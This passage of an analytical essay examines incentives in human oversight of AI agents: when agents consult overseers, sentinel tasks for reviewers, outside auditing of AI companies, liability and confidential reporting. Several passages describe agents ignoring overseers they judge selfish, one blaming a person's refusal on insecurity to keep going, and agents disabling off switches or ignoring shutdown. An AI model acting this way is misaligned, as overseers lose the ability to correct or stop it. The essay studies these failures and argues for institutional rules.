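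An agent that stops asking because it expects a useless answer can also cause avoidable harm. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket which its human operator can't see. Retrieving an item would lose 840 on average with the bracket broken, but would gain 430 if the shelf were sound. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she expects to gain 49 (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840) and would let the robot continue. The robot knows this, so it doesn't ask. If they had agreed beforehand that a question meant danger, she would have stopped it.

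Tong assumes that the robot and the operator want the same thing. Even then, paying the operator for every question could undermine their agreement, because if the robot asked about every shelf to keep her busy, its questions would no longer work as warnings.

### An agent that judges its overseers

Letting an agent stop consulting overseers it judges to be self-interested is risky, because a dangerous agent could escape correction this way. *Human Control* (2023) quotes an earlier definition of a *corrigible* agent as one that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". An agent that may ignore any overseer it considers selfish is corrigible only as long as it trusts her motives.

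An agent's opinion of an overseer's motives could easily be wrong, as it probably was when an agent blamed Scott Shambaugh's refusal on insecurity. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks might be especially prone to such explanations, because they give it a reason to disregard a refusal and continue.

The agent's estimates of risk could also be wrong. In the illustration, the agent believes an action fails 10 per cent of the time, so it expects to gain 1.5 per action by ignoring the overseer who refuses half the good actions (5 against 3.5). If the true rate is above about 13 per cent, asking her is better. At 30 per cent, acting alone loses 5 on average, while asking her yields 2.5. Such errors are likely, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the cases they examined.

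The off-switch game doesn't remove the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of its goal has reason to accept the switch only if the human is perfectly rational. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that even an agent uncertain about its goal can ignore a shutdown command if its designers have described the possible goals wrongly. A single sign error, which makes the agent treat something bad as good, can be enough. Such an agent would also misjudge whose corrections to trust.

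### Changing the rules instead of the agent's loyalty

It is better for institutions to decide who gets consulted and for the agent to follow their rules. Moen's company could test her with sentinel tasks, calculate whether her reviews are worth their cost, and then change which actions need her approval. The agent could supply evidence, such as how many of her refusals other engineers later reversed, but it would have to keep asking her until the company changed the rule. Neither Moen nor the product team should write the rule, since she gains from being asked and the team gains when nobody asks.

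Agents seem fairly good at following explicit rules about when to ask for approval. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), models from five families acted without asking in only 2 of 600 cases where a written policy required approval. These were test cases, and an agent under pressure to finish real work might do worse.

Clearer rules can also reduce needless questions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models were told that some actions needed approval. When the researchers replaced that instruction with a sentence limiting approval to actions for which the rules or the user required it, episodes with unnecessary requests fell from 278 to 112 out of 1,920. The agents still asked about as often when approval was required, and the number of unauthorised actions didn't change significantly.

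The rule for when to consult can even be separate from the agent. In a separate task, You and colleagues kept the model's and the expert's answers fixed but used a simple formula to choose between them. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A formula based on each model's average accuracy did as well as one based on its confidence in each answer, so an institution may not need to know much about individual cases.

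Institutions may also have good reasons to keep consulting an overseer whose answers currently add little. In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, from *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation that wants a person to put effort into learning about her options is more likely to leave the decision to her, even if an AI's choices would serve the organisation better. This is because she has less reason to learn about decisions she can't make. An agent that considered each request separately would miss this reason for consulting an overseer.

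Under this approach, agents will sometimes follow bad rules. In the illustration, a company that took 1,000 requests to notice its defensive overseer would lose 1,500 in total compared with letting the agent act alone. With the lenient overseer, it would lose about 460. The result can also be worse than wasted value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a fully corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything. The agent describes a harmful action truthfully, waits for permission, receives it and goes ahead. The same proof includes an agent that disables its off switch and does only good, so an agent can also produce good results without being obedient.

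An institution could limit this damage by letting the agent be more cautious than its rules require, but never less. The agent could decline an action it expects to be harmful, even after Moen approves it, but it couldn't skip a required question or resist an order to stop. This would protect people from an overseer who approves everything, but not from one who refuses too much. Customers would have to put up with her refusals until the company changed the rule.

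## Can overseers be rewarded for good outcomes instead?

A company could pay its overseers for correct decisions. But a good AI system is usually right, so an overseer who approves everything without looking would earn nearly as much as one who checks.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. A rational company may respond by relying on the AI alone, delaying its adoption, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

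Other economic models support the same conclusion. Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025) finds that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so her employer must pay more to keep her from shirking. In Fahn, Li and Sun's *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), AI makes satisfactory work especially cheap, which makes excellent work more expensive to motivate.

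### The price of a careful check

Suppose checking a case takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and catches 80 per cent of the AI's errors. If she doesn't check, she submits the AI's answer. The company pays her a fixed amount for every answer that turns out to be correct. Checking raises her chance of being paid by 0.8p, where p is the AI's error rate, so it is worth the effort only if the payment is at least 1/(0.8p) dollars. The last column of the table assumes each error costs the company $5,000.

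| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer needed to make her check | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $400 |
| 1% | $125 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $4 |

Even at the lowest error rate, a check is worth doing because it prevents a loss of $4 for $1 of effort. But the company would have to pay the reviewer about $1,250 per case to do it. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the company would pay $125 to avoid a loss of $40. The reviewer would receive nearly all of that money for answers that the AI would have got right without her.

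Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove two general versions of this result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, even if the company checks only a random sample. They then allow more complicated schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum average payment then grows much more slowly, but still without limit, with the logarithm of 1/p. This means it rises by the same amount each time errors become ten times rarer.

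Both results assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the company could fine the reviewer, it could get the same effort at an error rate of 0.1 per cent by paying $1.25 per case and deducting $1,250 for each error she missed. But missing a single error would cost her the pay for 1,000 cases. If she could also refuse doubtful cases, the fine would encourage defensive refusal.

The proof for complicated schemes also requires one payment rule that works at every error rate. A company that knew its AI was wrong 0.1 per cent of the time could offer about $2,220 for a batch of 1,000 answers without a mistake, which would cost less than $2 per case on average. But to pay the bonus honestly, it would have to find out whether all 1,000 answers were right, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do.

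### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to pay reviewers for catching sentinel tasks. The company replaces the AI's output with an answer it knows to be wrong in a randomly chosen share of cases, ρ, and pays the reviewer a bonus, b, if she corrects it. She has to decide how carefully to look before she knows which answers are planted.

In the example above, planting errors in 5 per cent of cases and paying $25 for each one she corrects would make checking worthwhile, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1. The bonuses would average $1 per case whether the AI was wrong 10 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent. When the reviewer can choose any level of effort, e, she works up to the point where:

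ρ μ(b) q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to her, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much of a burden that extra effort is to her. The AI's error rate doesn't appear because she earns the bonus for catching errors the company planted, not the AI's own.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on real survey and protein data with simulated reviewers. It reached the same statistical precision as other methods for roughly 70 to 80 per cent less money. The simulated reviewers followed the model's assumptions about how people respond to bonuses, so the savings depend on real reviewers doing the same.

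The method fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors, because they will then check only those. The bonus needed depends on how likely a reviewer thinks it is that the ordinary case in front of her is planted. If she has learned to spot most planted errors and puts that chance at 1 per cent, the bonus has to rise from $25 to $125. If she can always tell, no bonus will make her check ordinary cases. Yin and colleagues therefore favour reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected, since nothing about them looks artificial. Altering correct answers is easier on a large scale, but the alterations have to resemble natural errors. Old mistakes could also become outdated, because a new model may fail in ways that the previous one didn't.

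Yin and colleagues' reviewers have to supply the right answer, but an overseer of AI agents can only approve or refuse. She could collect every bonus by refusing everything, so her employer would also have to plant harmless requests and penalize her for refusing them.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for more than 20 years. Software known as *threat image projection* adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After judging the bag, the screener sees a message saying that the threat was artificial.

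Planted threats may help even if nobody is paid for catching them, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Newly trained American airport screeners later showed the same pattern.

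Further experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there, but are no worse at telling a target from clutter. Frequent planted threats should therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms. Short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, helped volunteers keep finding rare targets afterwards. An employer might get more from a few minutes of such practice each day than from spreading the same number of planted threats across a shift.

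A high score on planted images doesn't guarantee that screeners will stop a real attacker, who can choose a method that isn't in the image library. By 2015, American airports had been showing screeners planted images for years. That year, according to leaked results, undercover US government investigators still got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests included body searches, so they don't measure X-ray screening alone.

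Planted errors also test only whether an overseer notices a problem, not whether she would report a real one that threatened her next assignment. A reviewer employed by Boeing, for instance, could have caught every planted error at no risk to his career and still kept quiet about a flaw that would delay the aircraft.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on that problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' terms:

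- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

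Under the new terms, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical difference between a plant's pollution and the average). The worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new terms applied. A lack of skill can't explain this difference, because the same firms did both kinds of audit. The plants under the new terms were also chosen at random, so they are unlikely to have been cleaner or more honest than the others. This is much stronger evidence about incentives than the history of any single disaster.

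The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment and a flat fee remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, but without back-checks she might collect the fee and invent the readings. Central payment also gives power to whoever runs the pool. If an official could quietly steer assignments to favoured audit firms, auditors would depend on that official for work, as they once depended on the plants.

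### The auditors that AI companies will hire

Six AI companies are about to hire outside auditors under terms that look more like Gujarat's old system. In an accord with the White House signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised controls on the risks of their most advanced models. Each company is to have an internal team check these controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and a board committee receive the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

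*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company later committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and, unless it arranges otherwise, pays for the audit. The published commitments include no central pool and no outside body to assign auditors. Minimum internal standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company could agree on the scope of an audit before settling the standards its controls must meet.

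Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls that it had helped to design. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asks for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both stand to gain from strict qualifications, which would favour established auditing firms, including the one Desai runs, which sells this service, but anyone can check their main point against the accord.

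Besides fees, a company can influence its auditor through job offers and future access to its models. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has published rules on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises these rules for overlooking pending job offers and for being unable to stop companies from using future access as leverage. An evaluator can't work without access, so an invitation to return may be worth more to it than the fee. In the approval threshold, a favourable report has a positive F, which is the value of the future work it brings.

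A version of the Gujarat system for AI would therefore have to guarantee access as well as payment. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors from a list of qualified firms, regardless of their past conclusions. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model.

Auditing AI companies this way would be harder than auditing factories. Gujarat's technicians measured known pollutants against a legal limit, but no single measurement shows whether an AI company's controls work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of these evaluations and the evaluators' independence. Few firms have the expertise, and a new auditor would need time to learn each company's systems. Back-checks could also lead auditors to prefer tests that are easy to repeat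 over an open-ended search for unfamiliar dangers.

In Gujarat, auditors reported to a regulator that could penalise a polluting plant, which gave the plant a reason to clean up once its auditor told the truth. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so an honest report might change less, even if the auditor were completely independent.

### Moving the liability

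If an overseer refuses good requests because she fears blame, she needs to bear less of it. The law could place liability on the deployer or the manufacturer unless the overseer was reckless. That would lower her blame ratio and give the company that designs her job a reason to provide better tools, more time and hard limits on dangerous actions.

Medicine provides good evidence for the first effect. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for malpractice but other patients could. Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital treatment by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. The comparison is unusually good at separating the effect of fear of lawsuits from the effects of a doctor's skill, tiredness or training. But the study covered ordinary care without AI, so overseers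 of AI might respond more or less strongly.

Whether the company then improves safety depends on what it can control. In the early twentieth century, American states made employers pay compensation for most workplace injuries. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell afterwards, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mining rose. One explanation is that factory owners could put guards on their machines, while mine owners couldn't easily watch men working in scattered underground rooms. The miners had less financial reason to be careful because they now received more compensation if they were hurt.

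An AI company is in both positions, because it can put a hard limit on what an agent may do but can't easily see whether an overseer reads a request. If the law protected the overseer completely, she might approve requests without reading them, so her employer would still need sentinel tasks or some other test of attention. The employer could also undo the transfer by dismissing anyone who had approved a harmful action.

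Liability rules can influence how often a system asks for help. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives itself, but she has to take over when the car asks her to, and she is responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover has passed. A manufacturer could reduce its own risk by having the car hand over early and often. If liability passed from an AI agent's developer to the person who approved the agent's actions, the developer would have a similar reason to make the agent ask about every doubtful action. To prevent this, a court or regulator would need to consider whether the person had enough time and information to make the decision.

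### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Moving liability affects who pays after a harm, while protected reporting is meant to reveal problems earlier by making it safer for people to admit their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

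NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a licence, so people have less to fear from telling it the truth. An equivalent for AI would let an overseer tell an outside body that she had approved 300 commands in a day without reading most of them, which her employer's records of the approvals would not show.

Such protection seems to produce more reports. After Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports of aircraft coming too close to each other roughly tripled. Many earlier incidents had probably gone unreported, since the actual number is unlikely to have tripled so suddenly. The increase doesn't show that flying became safer, and there was no comparison group.

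Immunity gives people a reason to file reports for their own protection. An overseer might report every doubtful approval, much as banks report customers they don't really suspect to the authorities, and the serious cases would then be harder to find. The organisation can help prevent this by refusing immunity for deliberate misconduct and by asking what went wrong in enough detail that a report takes some effort. Some people stay silent because they expect to be ignored, as many of the FAA's own safety staff did, so the organisation also has to reply to reports and say what it changed.

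### Counting wrongful refusals

Ingrid Moen, the fictional engineer, refuses too much because she can be blamed only for her approvals. Her company could correct this by penalizing both kinds of mistake in proportion to the damage they do. If a good action brings a benefit of 10 and a bad one does a harm of 40, she would lose a quarter as many points for refusing a good action as for approving a bad one, which would make her blame ratio 1.

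The company would first have to find out which refusals were wrong. It could try a random sample of the refused actions on an isolated copy of its system, where failure would do no damage. If that were impossible, a second engineer could judge the same requests without knowing Moen's answers.

An overseer's score should depend on the quality of her decisions, not on how the actions turn out. Suppose she approves 20 actions in a year, each worth taking despite a 10 per cent risk of failure. She should expect two failures, but there is a 13 per cent chance of four or more. If the company judged her only on outcomes, she could lose a bonus through bad luck and learn to refuse good requests.

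American drug regulation shows the risk of penalizing overseers for caution. Drug reviewers have long faced more public anger over a dangerous drug they approved than over a useful one they delayed. In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and set deadlines for its decisions. Reviews became much faster. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the paper's data. If the pattern is real, the deadlines penalized all delay, including delay that careful reviewers needed.

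Moen's company could make the same mistake by counting every slow answer as a wrongful refusal. It should count a request for more information against her only if a competent colleague would have decided without it. Planting requests with known answers, some safe and some dangerous, would help the company notice when Moen and the second engineer share a mistaken belief.

### Fewer reviews, with more time for each

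A company can also make checking cheaper by asking for it less often. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets ten of them wrong. If the company paid for correct answers, it would need to offer $125 per case to have all of them checked, or about $125,000 in total. If it could pick out 50 doubtful cases that contained eight of the ten errors, the error rate among them would be 16 per cent, and about $7.80 per case would be enough, or less than $400 in total. The reviewer would be more likely to find an error in each case she checked, and the company could afford to give her more time.

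Bastani and Cachon's work supports this approach. It favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then tell when to check its work, as Wharton explains. Cachon expects better results from anything that makes inspection quicker or easier. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports the economist Alex Moehring's suggestion to automate cases where the AI is highly confident and move people to harder ones.

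Moehring's own research also shows that effort isn't the whole problem. In a study with hundreds of radiologists, an AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those who could use the tool did no better on average than those who couldn't. They considered its predictions but gave them too little weight, and treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own even though both often rested on the same information. Paying these radiologists to try harder might not have helped, but sending them only the scans they read better than the AI might have. The Swedish screening trial, in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, is encouraging evidence for redirecting human attention this way.

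There is less direct evidence for AI agents. In Anthropic's test, people who approved agents' commands caught fewer dangerous ones as a session went on, which is a reason to ask for their approval less often. But nobody has yet shown that people stop most dangerous commands when they see only a few.

When fewer cases need review, the company has a reason to label too many of them safe, because it saves money on each one. An AI that is confident but wrong will also fail to refer the cases that most need attention. Overseers who are paid by the case lose work when they are consulted less, so they have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous the cases are. A salary would remove that reason. The company could also have someone review a small random sample of the cases it had labelled safe, chosen by an outsider. In the example, the two errors among the other 950 cases would go unnoticed without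 such a sample. Even a sample of 100 would have only about a 20 per cent chance of including either error, so the company would need to keep sampling for many months before it could be confident that its filter worked.
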